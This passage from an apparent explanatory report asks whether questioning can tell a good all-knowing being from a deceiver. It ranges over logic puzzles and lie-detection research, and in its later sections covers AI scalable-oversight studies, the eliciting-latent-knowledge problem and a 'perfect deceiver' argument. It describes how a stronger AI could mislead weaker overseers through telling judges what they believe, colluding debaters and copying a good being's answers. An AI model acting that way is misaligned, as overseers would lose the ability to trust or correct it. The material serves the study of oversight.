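3. There is therefore a different truth for each subset, so there are at least as many truths as subsets.
4. By Cantor's theorem, there are more subsets than there are members of the set.
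5. There are therefore more truths than the set contains, so it isn't the set of all truths.

Grim argues that no omniscient being exists, because everything it knew would form a set of all truths, and there is no such set.

The philosopher Alvin Plantinga agrees that there is probably no set of all truths but doesn't think omniscience requires one. He debated the issue with Grim in letters published as *Truth, Omniscience, and Cantorian Arguments* (Plantinga and Grim, 1993). Plantinga points out that people can sensibly say that every proposition is either true or not true without first collecting all propositions into a set. In the same way, he argues, God can know every true proposition even though those propositions don't form a set.

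Grim replied that the difficulty doesn't depend on sets. He reworked the argument to show that even if all truths share the property of being true without forming a set, there would be more truths than things with that property. The new version uses a second property, which plays the same part as the committee of people who don't belong to the committees they serve. Plantinga denied that this second property exists. He admitted that the denial was uncomfortable, but found it less uncomfortable than giving up all statements about every proposition. Grim objected that Plantinga had no general rule for deciding which properties to reject. Plantinga answered that when plausible premises lead to a contradiction, one should give up the least plausible.

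Plantinga's other objection was that Grim couldn't state his own conclusion. The claim that no proposition is about all propositions is itself about all propositions, so if it were true, it wouldn't exist. Any general argument for it would also need at least one premise about all propositions. If the argument were sound, that premise wouldn't exist, so the argument can't be sound. Grim called this "a beautiful and deep piece of work" and proposed to draw no general conclusion. Instead, he would take each supposed totality of truths as someone put it forward and show that it left something out. Plantinga doubted that Grim could do even this without premises that depended on there being propositions about all propositions, and the two ended their exchange without agreeing.

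Lembke (2012) holds that Plantinga decisively refuted the argument. Catterson (2023), in *Truth without truths*, finds Plantinga's solution incomplete, because on most accounts of creation God chose a world as a whole and would need to have the whole truth about it in mind. Catterson proposes that truth is more like water than like a collection of dogs. One can divide water into portions in many ways, but there is no correct answer to how many waters there are. On this view, an omniscient being would know the whole truth, but there would be no definite number of truths to know.

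Plantinga seems to have the better case on the narrow question. The ordinary definition of omniscience refers to every true proposition but not to a set of them, and Grim can't easily rule out talking about every proposition without doing so himself. But someone still has to explain which premise of the reworked argument is false, and Plantinga's policy of giving up the least plausible one doesn't explain that.

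If Grim is right, the standard definition of omniscience as knowledge of every truth fails. Plantinga suggests that we could then define it as the greatest possible perfection of knowledge, but he concedes that Grim's argument might imply that no greatest degree exists. Some philosophers already use weaker definitions for other reasons. Bruce Langtry, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, considers God omniscient if no defect or limitation in God's cognitive capacities prevents him from knowing any truth. A being could meet that standard even if some truths were unknowable for another reason.

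Bass argued that no being could know that it was omniscient, whereas Grim's argument, if it works, means there is no complete set of truths for any being to know. So a voice that said "I know everything" and one that said "Nobody could, because there is no everything to know" might have exactly the same knowledge, and the questioner shouldn't take the second reply as an admission of ignorance.

### Which claims can the questioner check?

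The voice can sometimes prove that a question is unanswerable. Suppose the questioner asks for the largest prime number and the voice replies that there isn't one. If she suggests 13, the voice tells her to multiply all the primes up to 13 and add 1, which gives 30,031. Dividing this by any of those primes leaves a remainder of 1, so its prime factors must all be larger than 13. They are 59 and 509. The same method works for any other prime she suggests, so there is no largest one. She can follow this proof, which goes back to Euclid, without trusting the voice. She can do the same with the proofs about "Will you answer no?" and the defied prediction.

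Other claims rest on the being's word. If it says there is no fact yet about what Jones will do tomorrow, she can study the arguments, but philosophers who have spent years on them still disagree. If it says the answer is beyond her understanding, she has even less evidence to judge by, because a patient teacher and a fraud could both say this.

In *The NP genie*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson imagines a genie whose answers never require trust, because it can answer only by pointing to ordinary evidence that any competent person could examine. If asked what happened to Malaysia Airlines Flight 370, for example, it might say where the wreckage is. Aaronson adds that the genie's failure to provide evidence is also valuable information, because it means no such evidence exists.

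That inference holds for Aaronson's genie, which always produces evidence if there is any, but not for a voice that can withhold what it knows. If the voice says that nothing remains of the aircraft, the questioner can't check this without searching the whole ocean. A single example can often prove that something exists, but proving that it doesn't exist usually takes a general argument or a complete search.

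An ignorant being could exploit this by calling every hard question unanswerable. The questioner can test whether the voice is doing so by asking several kinds of questions. The table shows what she could expect from a good omniscient being, an omniscient deceiver and a bluffer who knows no more than an ordinary person. It assumes all three are willing to reply.

| Question | Good omniscient being | Omniscient deceiver | Ignorant bluffer |
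|---|---|---|---|
| Paradoxical: "Will you answer no to this question?" | Explains why neither reply can be true | Gives the same explanation | Says yes or no, or repeats an explanation he has read |
| Hard but answerable: "What are the prime factors of this 400-digit number?" | Gives the factors | Gives the factors | Guesses wrongly, or calls the question unanswerable |
| Obscure: "How many fish were in this lake at noon on the day Caesar died?" | Gives the true number | Gives the true number or a false one | Makes up a number |

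Only the factoring question reliably exposes the bluffer. He can't give the factors, and he can't excuse himself by saying the question has no answer, because every whole number above 1 is either prime or a product of primes. The paradoxical question catches only a careless bluffer, since anyone can learn the right reply from a book on logic. The question about the fish exposes nobody, because a made-up number sounds just like a true one. A question about something obscure that she could look up later would be a better test.

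None of the three questions distinguishes the good being from the deceiver. The deceiver has the same reason to reply correctly to the first two as it had to name the face-down card, so the likelihood ratio for a correct reply is about 1. The deceiver may lie about the fish, but the questioner can't tell if it does.

### "What should I ask you, and what is the answer?"

The questioner might ask a being that knows much more than she does to choose the question. Aaronson repeats a standard joke in which someone asks a wise master what question to ask and what its answer is. The master replies that the question is the one he has just been asked and the answer is the one he is giving.

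Markosian (1997) turned the joke into a puzzle in *The Paradox of the Question*. An angel appears at a philosophy conference and promises to answer one question truthfully. The philosophers have a day to choose it. They reject "What is the answer to the best question we could ask?" because the reply might be "seven", which would mean nothing to them without the question. Finally they ask for the ordered pair of the best question they could ask and its answer. The angel replies that the pair consists of the question they have just asked and the answer it is now giving, and then disappears. Markosian asks what went wrong.

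Sider (1997), in *On the Paradox of the Question*, points out that the angel's reply is false. The reply implies that the philosophers asked the best possible question. For Sider, a good question is one whose answer would benefit humanity. But the reply is useless, and the philosophers would have done better to ask how to change the oil in a car. Sider concludes that the "angel" is an impostor.

The philosophers caught the being in a false statement using only logic and the obvious fact that its answer was useless to them, even though it might know far more than they did. They learned that it broke its promise to answer truthfully, but not whether it was lying, mistaken or joking. A capable deceiver would have given a better answer.

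According to Wasserman and Whitcomb, the philosophers wrongly assumed that one question was better than all the others. Suppose the best question were how to end world hunger. If the philosophers asked for the best question and its answer, they would learn how to end world hunger and also that this was the best thing to ask. If that extra information is worth having, the question about world hunger wasn't the best after all. The same argument works against any other candidate, and Sider had already shown that the philosophers' own question wasn't the best either. So a truthful angel should have told them that there was no pair consisting of the best question and its answer.

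Sider found a version that is harder to dismiss, in which the philosophers ask for *one of* the best questions and its answer. If their question is itself one of the best, the angel could reply with the same useless joke. Questions like the one about world hunger don't seem to carry that risk, so the philosophers' question isn't one of the best. But then the joke would be a false answer, and the philosophers would get one of the best questions and its answer. That seems to make their question as good as any other.

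Wasserman and Whitcomb offer two solutions. The first is that there may be no best questions, because for every question there is a better one. Sider had anticipated this by giving the philosophers only fifteen seconds to speak, which leaves finitely many questions to choose from. The second solution works however many questions there are. An unhelpful angel can give a useless answer to any question, so Sider's question is no riskier than the rest. Asked for the solution to world hunger, the angel could say, "The solution to world hunger is the solution to world hunger."

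This shows that a being can be always truthful and still unhelpful. Wasserman and Whitcomb try to prevent this by wording the question so that an unhelpful reply would be false. Roughly, they would ask the angel to name something such that telling them about it would benefit them as much as anything it could say. Suppose the angel replies "Darrel", a name it has privately given to some suitable subject. It has now told them something about Darrel, and they have gained nothing, so the answer is false, and an angel that never says anything false can't give it.

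If a greater benefit were always possible, the angel could truthfully answer that there is no greatest one. Wasserman and Whitcomb therefore add a fallback request for an enormous benefit.

Croesus might have done better with a question like this. Delphi's prophecy was true, but hearing it led to his ruin, so an oracle that never spoke falsely couldn't have given it in reply to such a question. But the method works only if the being is truthful. A deceiver could, however the question was worded, say "Darrel" or something more plausible and more harmful. Varzi, whose own question also relies on the angel's cooperation, says he is assuming "an angel, not a evil spirit".

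### What stumping the voice would prove

Suppose the questioner asks, "Will you answer no to this question?" and the voice falls silent. Neither a good omniscient being, a deceiver nor a bluffer could have given a true yes or no, so the lack of a true answer doesn't help her tell which of them she is talking to. She has found a limit of logic, or at least of the replies she would accept. If she accepted a full sentence, the voice could tell her everything there is to know about the matter.

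A voice that simply says "yes" gives her more evidence, because it has said something false when it could have stayed silent or explained the problem. If it was speaking seriously, it can't be both all-knowing and unwilling to say anything false. But she still can't tell whether it is dishonest or just didn't understand the question.

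## When does questioning expose a liar?

In some logic puzzles, a single well-chosen question gets the truth out of a liar, even when the questioner doesn't know he is one. In the Bible, Daniel exposes two liars by asking each of them the same question. Both methods depend on limits to what the liars can do, though the limits are quite different.

### The liar who must always lie

The logician Raymond Smullyan wrote many puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose a traveller there comes to a fork and wants to know whether the left-hand road leads to town. She can ask a man nearby, but she doesn't know whether he is a knight or a knave. If she asks "Does the left-hand road lead to town?", a knight and a knave will give opposite answers, so she can't tell from the reply whether it does.

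She should instead ask, "If I asked you whether this road leads to town, would you say yes?" Suppose it does. A knight would say yes to the plain question, so he truthfully answers yes to the longer one. A knave would say no to the plain question, but he has to lie about that too, so he also answers yes. The table gives all four cases.

| Does the road lead to town? | Speaker | Answer to the plain question | Answer to the longer question |
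|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Knight | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Knave | No | Yes |
| No | Knight | No | No |
| No | Knave | Yes | No |

The answer to the longer question is correct in every row, because the knave's two lies cancel out. The traveller learns where the road goes but not whether the man is a knight or a knave, since both give the same answer. To find that out, she can ask whether two and two make four, because a knave has to say no.

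A knave is therefore a very poor deceiver. He always lies, even about his own answers, so anyone who knows this can work out the truth from what he says. A man who simply wanted the traveller to get lost would answer yes to both versions of her question if the road led into a swamp, but he would also tell her some truths, such as that two and two make four.

### Three gods, one of whom answers at random

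In 1996 the philosopher George Boolos published what he called the hardest logic puzzle ever. Three gods named True, False and Random stand in an unknown order. True always speaks truly, False always speaks falsely, and Random does one or the other by chance. The questioner has to work out which god is which by asking three yes-or-no questions, each addressed to one god. The gods understand English, but they answer "da" or "ja", and she doesn't know which word means yes.

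The foreign words are the easier part. *A simple solution to the hardest logic puzzle ever* (Rabern and Rabern, 2008) uses a version of the traveller's question: "If I asked you whether such-and-such is true, would you say 'ja'?" True and False will both reply "ja" if such-and-such is true and "da" if it isn't, whichever word means yes. Suppose such-and-such is true and "ja" means no. True would answer the plain question with "da", so he wouldn't say "ja", and he reports this by saying no, which is "ja". False would answer the plain question with "ja", but he has to deny that he would, and his word for no is also "ja".

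Random is harder to deal with, because the questioner learns nothing from an answer decided by a coin toss. She needs to make sure that his answer can't mislead her. Nautilus' *How to Solve the World's Hardest Logic Puzzle* also describes an easier puzzle about cards that shows how to do this. A dealer lays two aces and a jack face down in a row. The player points to one card and asks the dealer a yes-or-no question. He answers truthfully if the card is an ace and at random if it is the jack. She then has to pick out an ace.

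She can point to the middle card and ask whether the left one is an ace. If the dealer says yes, she picks the left card, and if he says no, she picks the right. When the middle card is an ace, his answer is true and leads her to the other ace. When the middle card is the jack, his answer means nothing, but both of the other cards are aces, so she picks an ace either way.

The same idea works with the gods, whom Boolos labels A, B and C. The questioner asks B, "If I asked you whether A is Random, would you say 'ja'?" If he says "ja", she turns to C, and if he says "da", she turns to A. Either way, the god she turns to isn't Random. If B is Random, neither of the others is. She asks this god whether he is True and then whether B is Random, both in the "would you say 'ja'?" form. From his answers, she can work out which god is which.

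Rabern and Rabern noticed that Boolos had accidentally let the questioner get reliable answers from Random. According to Boolos's instructions, a coin in Random's brain determines whether he speaks truly or falsely. If the questioner asks what he would say "in your current mental state", he answers as either True or False would, and both answers are reliable. Rabern and Rabern therefore changed the puzzle so that the coin determines whether he says "da" or "ja", regardless of the question. An unpredictable god can still give useful answers if he sticks to truth or falsehood throughout each answer.

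### What silence can reveal

Rabern and Rabern also use questions that a god can't answer, like the self-falsifying question in the previous section. Suppose the questioner asks a god whether he will answer this very question with his word for no. True can't answer truthfully, and Rabern and Rabern imagine that his head explodes. False can use his word for no, because that reply is false, and the modified Random will say anything. So if the god fails to answer, he must be True.

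Silence gives each question a third outcome, which can reduce the number of questions she needs. The three gods can stand in six orders. Two questions with two outcomes each can distinguish at most four possibilities, but with three outcomes each they could distinguish up to nine.

To show how one question can separate three cases, Rabern and Rabern imagine three truthful gods, Zephyr, Eurus and Aeolus, who speak English. The questioner asks A whether at least one of the following is true:

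1. B is Eurus.
2. B is Zephyr, and A is going to answer no to this question.

If B is Eurus, A says yes. If B is Aeolus, both statements are false and A says no. If B is Zephyr, A is in effect being asked whether he will answer no, so he has no truthful reply. Rabern and Rabern adapt this method to solve Boolos's original puzzle in two questions.

In 2010, Gabriel Uzquiano solved the version with the modified Random in two questions. He also relied on questions that True and False can't answer, such as whether they would agree with Random about a certain fact. Neither god knows how Random's coin will land, so neither can be sure whether an answer would be true or false, and both stay silent. They could answer if they could foresee the coin toss, so Uzquiano used a self-defeating question for that case. He then proposed a harder puzzle in which Random may also stay silent.

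In *Why the hardest logic puzzle ever cannot be solved in less than three questions*, Wheeler and Barahona prove that nobody can solve Uzquiano's version of the puzzle in two questions.

1. Whichever god the questioner addresses first might be Random, who could say "da", say "ja" or stay silent whatever she asks.
2. His response therefore can't rule out either of the two orders in which he is Random.
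3. The other four orders have to share three possible responses, so at least one response is compatible with two or more of them.
4. After that response she has at least four orders left and one question, and three possible responses can't distinguish four orders.

The questioner could conclude that a silent god was not Random only because Random always answered. If Random might also stay silent, that conclusion no longer follows.

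### A liar who can choose

Wheeler and Barahona also introduce a god called Devious in place of False. Devious lies whenever he is certain he can, and otherwise responds like Random. A questioner can still identify all three gods in three questions by exploiting what Devious doesn't know. If Devious is asked whether he and Random would give the same answer about whether Lisbon is south of Oxford, he can't be sure which reply would be a lie.

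That solution fails if Devious can foresee how Random will respond. Wheeler and Barahona propose asking whether the two gods would agree at a future time the questioner chooses. The gods may know every answer Random would ever give, but they don't know which time the questioner will choose. The remedy therefore works only against a being that can't foresee the questioner's choices, which limits it to grade 1 on this report's scale of power.

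Even Devious has to lie when he can, whereas a real deceiver lies only when it helps. Nobody can find the truth by reversing a real deceiver's answers, because he hasn't promised to give false ones. The two ways to limit such a liar without telling him exactly when to lie are to restrict how often he lies and to surround him with honest people.

Spencer and Winkler (1992), in *Three Thresholds for a Liar*, study the first approach in a version of Twenty Questions. The answerer thinks of an object and may lie in up to a fixed share of his answers. If that share is below a certain threshold, the questioner can always find the object, and the number of questions she needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of objects. Above the threshold, no strategy guarantees success. The threshold is one half if the answerer must stay within his share at every point in the game, and one third if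 only the total at the end counts. It falls from one third to one quarter if he also sees all the questions before he answers any.

A small example shows how harmful it is to allow lies in a third of the answers. Suppose a prize is in one of three boxes, and the questioner may ask nine yes-or-no questions, of which the answerer may answer three falsely. Until a box is ruled out, he gives the answer that fits at least two boxes, so each answer would be a lie for at most one box. She can rule out a box only when four of his answers would have been lies if the prize were in it. Once she rules out one box, at most five answers can count against the other two. He can divide these so that neither box reaches four, and she is left with at least two boxes to choose between.

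Wildon (2009), in *Knights, spies, games and ballot sequences*, considers the second approach. A room contains knights, who always tell the truth, and spies, who lie or tell the truth as they please. They all know who is who, but the questioner knows only that knights outnumber spies. She can only ask a person in the room whether someone else there is a knight or a spy.

Suppose there are five people, so at most two are spies, and the questioner asks the others about Anna. If two of them say that Anna is a knight, she must be, because otherwise both lied and there are three spies. The questioner can then ask Anna about everyone else. If at some point more people have accused Anna than have supported her, at least half of the group consisting of Anna and everyone who has answered must be spies. The questioner can ignore that group and start again with the rest, among whom knights are still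 in the majority. Wildon proves that *n* + *l* − 1 questions are always enough for *n* people with at most *l* spies, which is six questions here, and that no method can guarantee success with fewer.

Wildon also examines a simpler method, in which the questioner asks everyone about each person and accepts the majority view. Spies make this method slowest by always telling the truth, because a spy who lies ends up in the minority and exposes himself. Someone free to lie may therefore do best by being honest throughout the interview, like the confidence trickster who repays his small loans.

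Wildon (2014) notes in *Searching for knights and spies* that without a majority of knights, the questioner may be unable to identify anyone for certain, even if she asks every permitted question. For example, suppose there are two knights and two spies, and each pair vouch for each other and accuse the other pair. Both pairs make the same claims, so she can't tell which pair are the knights. With a single voice, she has no majority to rely on. If several voices spoke to her, she would first have to establish that most of them were honest and that they didn't all belong to one being.

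### Susanna and the elders

Human liars can tell the truth when it suits them, but cross-examination often catches them anyway. One example is the story of Susanna, in chapter 13 of the Greek version of the Book of Daniel.

Susanna is the wife of a wealthy man in Babylon. Two elders, who are also judges, find her alone in her garden and threaten to accuse her of adultery unless she sleeps with them. She refuses. They testify that they saw her with a young man under a tree, and the assembly believes them and condemns her to death. Daniel objects, has the elders separated, and asks each of them which tree it was. One says a mastic tree and the other says an evergreen oak. The assembly puts the elders to death and frees Susanna.

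Daniel's method relied on three things:

- **Separate witnesses.** Neither elder could hear what the other said or signal to him.
- **Limited memory and foresight.** The elders had agreed on the main story, but they couldn't predict every question or memorise an answer to each one.
- **Facts the questioner could check.** Daniel could compare the two answers for himself. He could also have walked to the garden to see whether it had a mastic tree.

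The contradiction was good evidence but not proof. Honest witnesses often disagree about details, and one of them may not know much about trees. Suppose two honest witnesses would name the same tree 80% of the time, and two unprepared liars 10% of the time. Honest witnesses would then contradict each other 20% of the time and liars 90%, so a contradiction has a likelihood ratio of 0.20/0.90 and cuts the odds that the witnesses are honest to less than a quarter of what they were. Daniel could have made his case much stronger by also asking about the time of day, the young man's clothes and which way he ran.

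If the elders had named the same tree, the ratio would have been 8 in their favour. But if they had agreed on a tree beforehand, they would have been at least as likely as honest men to give matching answers, and the match would not have supported their story. One being speaking through two voices could match its answers to every question, if it could remember them, so their agreement would not be evidence either.

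### How well people detect lies

Most people are poor at telling whether someone is lying just by watching and listening. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined studies involving 24,483 judges who had no special aids or training. On average, the judges were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They correctly identified 61 per cent of true statements but only 47 per cent of lies.

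By these figures, a judge would call an honest speaker a liar 39% of the time and a lying speaker a liar 47% of the time. That verdict is only about 1.2 times as likely when the speaker is lying as when the speaker is honest, so it should barely change anyone's mind.

The communication researcher Timothy Levine and his colleagues have shown that people are much better at telling lies from truth when they can compare a speaker's words with relevant information. In *Content in Context Improves Deception Detection Accuracy*, Blair, Levine and Shaw (2010) gave some judges background information about the situation the speakers were describing. Across their experiments, these judges were right about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for judges without it.

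Good questions can help even more. *Expertise in Deception Detection Involves Actively Prompting Diagnostic Information Rather Than Passive Behavioral Observation* (Levine and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment in which students played a trivia game with a chance to cheat for money. An experienced interviewer then questioned 33 of them about whether they had cheated, and judged every one correctly. In a second experiment, five other experts conducted 89 interviews and judged 97.8 per cent correctly.

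The researchers then showed recordings of the interviews to students with no such experience. One group of 136 students judged the first expert's interviews with 79.1 per cent accuracy, and another group of 34 reached 93.6 per cent on a sample of the later interviews. The students couldn't ask questions, so they seem to have benefited from the ones the experts asked.

The results come from only six interviewers and one kind of cheating. The interviewers also had important advantages, since they knew what had happened in the game and what a cheat would have to hide, and the students had little practice at lying to investigators. These results give no reason to expect 97.8 per cent accuracy against a trained spy, let alone against a being that knows what the interviewer will ask.

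### When the answerer is more capable than the judge

Levine's interviewers were at least as capable as the people they questioned. AI researchers have begun to study the opposite situation, because they want people to be able to supervise systems that outperform them. They call this problem scalable oversight. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the research as designing procedures that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one.

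In an encouraging early study, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) had people answer difficult questions with the help of an unreliable language model, which they could question by chat. The people did substantially better than the model alone, and also better than they did without it. They could apparently use what it knew while rejecting some of its mistakes, though an unreliable model isn't necessarily trying to mislead anyone.

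Another series of experiments used advisers who did have a reason to mislead. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023) describes one in which every participant was human. Judges chose between two answers to a question about a story they hadn't read, which takes 20 to 45 minutes to read. Two debaters who had read the story argued for opposite answers, so one of them was always arguing for a falsehood. The judges could see only short excerpts that the debaters chose. In a second arrangement, the judge questioned a single consultant whose job was to argue for one answer, whether or not it was right.

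After months of practice, judges who heard both debaters were correct about 84 per cent of the time, roughly 10 percentage points more than judges with a single consultant. Debates were 68 per cent as long as consultations. Bowman explains that a judge with one consultant has to ask many more questions to avoid missing something important, whereas in a debate each side points out the flaws in the other's case.

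Even with two debaters, the judges confidently chose the wrong answer to 6 or 7 per cent of the questions. Bowman also raises two doubts about debate in general. Some true answers may have no supporting argument simple enough for a human judge to follow, and people may have blind spots that training cannot remove.

Someone questioning a single voice is like the judge with one consultant, but has fewer advantages. The judges in the experiment knew that the consultant had been told which side to take, and the excerpts they saw really came from the story.

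In 2024, two studies of debate between language models, one led by Akbir Khan and the other by Zachary Kenton, found that judges could become more accurate by hearing from more capable models. In Khan's study, language models that judged a debate were right 76 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent without any help. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without help.

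In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied what happens as the answerer's advantage grows. They had language models of different abilities play games in which one side tries to get past the other's scrutiny. They measured ability with Elo ratings, which are also used in chess, where a player rated 400 points below her opponent should score about one point in eleven.

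One of the games was Mafia, in which five villagers try to identify a single Mafia member. Each night the Mafia member eliminates a player, and each day the surviving players discuss their suspicions and vote someone out. More capable models were better at both hiding as the Mafia member and finding him, and finding improved faster with capability. A weak villager is still at a disadvantage against a strong Mafia member, however, because greater ability also helps the Mafia member hide.

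In Debate, the judge had to decide which of two models was arguing for the right answer. On the main set of questions, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at winning. Engels and colleagues expected this because the debaters were working against each other. They note that the result assumes the debaters are opponents. Two debaters that cooperated could mislead the judge, just as the elders might have saved themselves by agreeing on a tree.

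Engels and colleagues then calculated how well oversight would work across a gap of 400 points in general ability. Oversight could proceed in steps, with a trusted model checking a slightly stronger one, which would then check a stronger one still. Even with the best number of steps, the estimated chance of success was 51.7 per cent for Debate and 13.5 per cent for Mafia, and it was lower when the systems being checked were stronger. Smaller steps are easier, but all of them have to succeed. Five steps that each succeed 90 per cent of the time will all succeed only 59 per cent of the time.

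These percentages come from a model fitted to the results of particular games, so they shouldn't be applied directly to other situations. The systems involved are also far from omniscient. The results suggest that a judge's chances get worse as the gap widens, but they can't show what would happen if the gap were unlimited.

A more capable answerer may also be more convincing, whether or not it is right. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, report that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. A capable deceiver could therefore fool a questioner who believes whichever answer sounds best.

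### Learning to say what the judge believes

An answerer can mislead its judge even if nobody intended it to. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) explains how, discussing work by the Alignment Research Center. The centre uses the term "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK) for the problem of getting a system to report what it knows when the people asking can't check.

Suppose people train a system by asking it questions and rewarding the answers that a human judge marks as correct. They hope it will learn to say what is true, but it could instead learn to say what the judge believes. If the judge is right about all 100 training questions, both policies earn 100 marks, so the training doesn't favor honesty. If the judge is wrong about one, always telling the truth earns 99 marks while repeating the judge's beliefs still earns 100, so the training favors repeating the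 judge's beliefs.

A policy of answering honestly and a policy of saying what the judge believes or expects give different answers mainly when the judge is mistaken, which is when she needs the truth. Asking the system whether it is honest won't show her which policy it has learned. She would like the answer to be yes, and a system with either policy will say yes.

The centre considered having a better-informed person mark the answers. She would catch some of the ordinary judge's mistakes, but the same problem would return on questions that were beyond her too. It also considered favouring the simpler policy, because reporting what one knows should be simpler than working out what somebody else believes. That may not be true if the system's knowledge is very hard to put into human terms. The centre was not entirely satisfied with any of its dozen or so proposals.

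One of the proposals resembles a trick for catching a fake translator. Suppose a man hires someone to translate Chinese recordings, then begins to suspect that the translator is just telling him what he wants to hear. The man could secretly include a recording in Japanese. An honest translator will say that he doesn't understand it, while a fake may produce a translation as fluent as the others. The trick works only if the fake can't tell the two languages apart. A translator who knew both could say that the recording was in Japanese and go on lying about the Chinese.

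## Why can a perfect deceiver pass any verbal test of goodness?

A dishonest translator who knows both languages can pass a test by saying what an honest one would say. A perfect deceiver can do the same with any question, because it knows how a good being would answer, so no verbal test can expose it.

1. The deceiver knows what a good being would say in reply to each question.
2. It is able to say the same thing.
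3. It wants to pass, meaning that it wants the questioner to conclude that it is good.
4. It loses nothing by giving the good being's answer.
5. So each answer is just as probable from the deceiver as from a good being.
6. The likelihood ratio of every answer is therefore 1, and the questioner ends with the opinion she started with.

A deceiver counts as perfect here if the first four statements are true of it.

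The fifth step needs some care because a good being might not always give the same answer. Suppose she asks for a book recommendation, and a good being would name one title seven times in ten and another three times in ten. If a deceiver would always name the first, that answer would have a likelihood ratio of 0.7 and count slightly against the voice being good. A perfect deceiver therefore names each title as often as a good being would, and it copies the good being's pauses and refusals in the same way.

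The argument also assumes that the two beings have the same abilities. If the questioner knew that any good being she met would be omniscient, a hard enough factoring problem could expose a deceiver that wasn't. But goodness alone doesn't enable a speaker to say things that nobody else can say. A good being can't make itself recognisable to her by thinking of something cleverer to say, because an omniscient deceiver would know what it had thought of and could say the same thing.

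### Follow-up questions and tricks

Detectives catch liars by asking follow-up questions. Each lie restricts what the liar can say next, and eventually he contradicts himself or something the detective knows. A perfect deceiver avoids this because, after any series of questions and answers, it says what a good being would say next. It is therefore as likely as a good being to give each answer, so the likelihood ratio for each answer, given everything before it, is 1. The ratio for the whole conversation is the product of these ratios, so it is also 1, however many questions are asked.

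Choosing each question by tossing a coin doesn't help the questioner, because the deceiver hears the question before it has to answer and so doesn't need to foresee it. Even a deceiver at grade 1 on this report's scale of power could be perfect in this sense.

A perfect deceiver also has few lies to keep track of. A good being mostly tells the truth, so the deceiver can do the same and lie only about its own character and plans. If nobody asks about those, it might not have to lie at all. *Lying and deception in games* distinguishes lying from deception and points out that deception is possible without lying.

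Trick questions can't distinguish a perfect deceiver from a good being either. Suppose a questioner asks, "If you were a deceiver, how would you answer this?" A good being would say, "Exactly as I am answering now", so the deceiver says that too. She might then ask which of its earlier answers would have been different if a deceiver had given them. The truthful reply is "None, if it was capable enough", and both beings can give it.

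The questioner might finally say, "Prove that you are good." A good being could recite an argument that an all-knowing being must be good, but she doesn't know that the voice is all-knowing. It could remind her of the true and useful things it had told her, but a deceiver would have told her the same things. An honest being that saw this would reply that it couldn't prove its goodness by talking. A deceiver has a reason to give the same reply, because its candor may impress her.

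### A hundred questions

Suppose the questioner initially thinks the voice is equally likely to be a good being or a deceiver. She asks 100 questions, and the voice passes all of them. If a good being and a deceiver were both certain to pass, the probability that the voice is good is still 50 per cent.

Now suppose a deceiver slips on 1 per cent of questions, independently each time. Its chance of answering all 100 questions without a slip is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. The likelihood ratio for a clean run is therefore 1 divided by 0.37, or about 2.7, which raises the probability of goodness to about 73 per cent. After 300 clean answers, it would be about 95 per cent.

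If a deceiver would slip only once in 10,000 questions, 100 clean answers leave the questioner barely more than 50 per cent confident that the being is good. She would need about 29,000 clean answers to reach 95 per cent. At one a minute for eight hours a day, that would take two months.

These figures assume that a good being never fails. But the questioner may mark a good answer as bad, or a good being may occasionally say something that looks bad. The table shows how much evidence 100 passing answers in a row provide when each being might fail.

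| Good being fails | Deceiver fails | Chance that a good being passes all 100 | Chance that a deceiver passes all 100 | Probability of goodness after a clean run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Never | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Never | 1 question in 100 | 100% | 37% | 73% |
| 1 question in 100 | 2 questions in 100 | 37% | 13% | 73% |
| 1 question in 100 | 1 question in 100 | 37% | 37% | 50% |
| 1 question in 100 | Never | 37% | 100% | 27% |

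In the last row, a record with no failures is evidence against the voice's goodness, because a good being would probably have failed at least once. A perfect deceiver would therefore fail as often as a good being does, and on the same sorts of question.

A failure is also weaker evidence of deception if good beings can fail. In the second row, a single failure would prove that the voice was a deceiver. In the third row, exactly one failure in 100 would still slightly favour goodness, with a ratio of about 1.4.

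### Cicero's false oracle

A similar argument appears in Cicero's *Academica*, a dialogue about knowledge written in 45 BC. The Stoics held that some impressions are so clear that no false impression could be exactly like them, and that a wise person believes only these. The sceptics of Plato's Academy replied that for any true impression there could be a false one exactly like it. The Roman general Lucullus sets out the sceptics' arguments in the dialogue before he attacks them (translation on the website Attalus).

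One of these arguments starts from the Stoics' own belief that a god sends people dreams and oracles. It then proceeds by small steps.

1. The god can make false impressions persuasive.
2. If so, he can make persuasive ones that come very close to the truth.
3. If so, he can make ones that people can tell from the truth only with extreme difficulty.
4. If so, he can make ones that don't differ from the truth at all.

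Leitz calls this the "false oracle" and explains why the Stoics might have granted the first step. According to Plutarch, the Stoic Chrysippus said that god and the wise man put false images into people's minds. They want people only to act on these images, but people believe them out of weakness.

Lucullus compares the argument to the heap puzzle, in which someone adds one grain at a time and asks at each stage whether there is a heap yet. He also asks who would grant that the god can do everything, or that he would do this if he could. The first objection is fair, because a forger whose banknotes improve every year may still never make one that the bank can't detect.

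Both complaints have less force against a deceiver that talks. The god in Cicero has to counterfeit a whole experience, which he might do badly. The deceiver only has to produce words, and repeating a sentence exactly is no harder than repeating it roughly. Lucullus can also doubt that the god would deceive people even if he could, because he believes the god is good, but the questioner can't assume that of whoever she is questioning, because she is trying to find out whether it is good.

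Lucullus also accuses the sceptics of contradicting themselves by saying that some impressions are false, which implies that true and false ones differ, and then denying any difference. But two impressions can have different causes and still seem exactly alike. Similarly, a good being and a deceiver can want different things but say the same things.

Leitz doesn't count the false oracle as a full demon scenario. It would be indistinguishable from a true oracle, but it gives people no reason to doubt that they are looking at a tree. The voice is similar, since it may be lying about itself while the questioner's eyes and memory work normally.

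### Cheap talk

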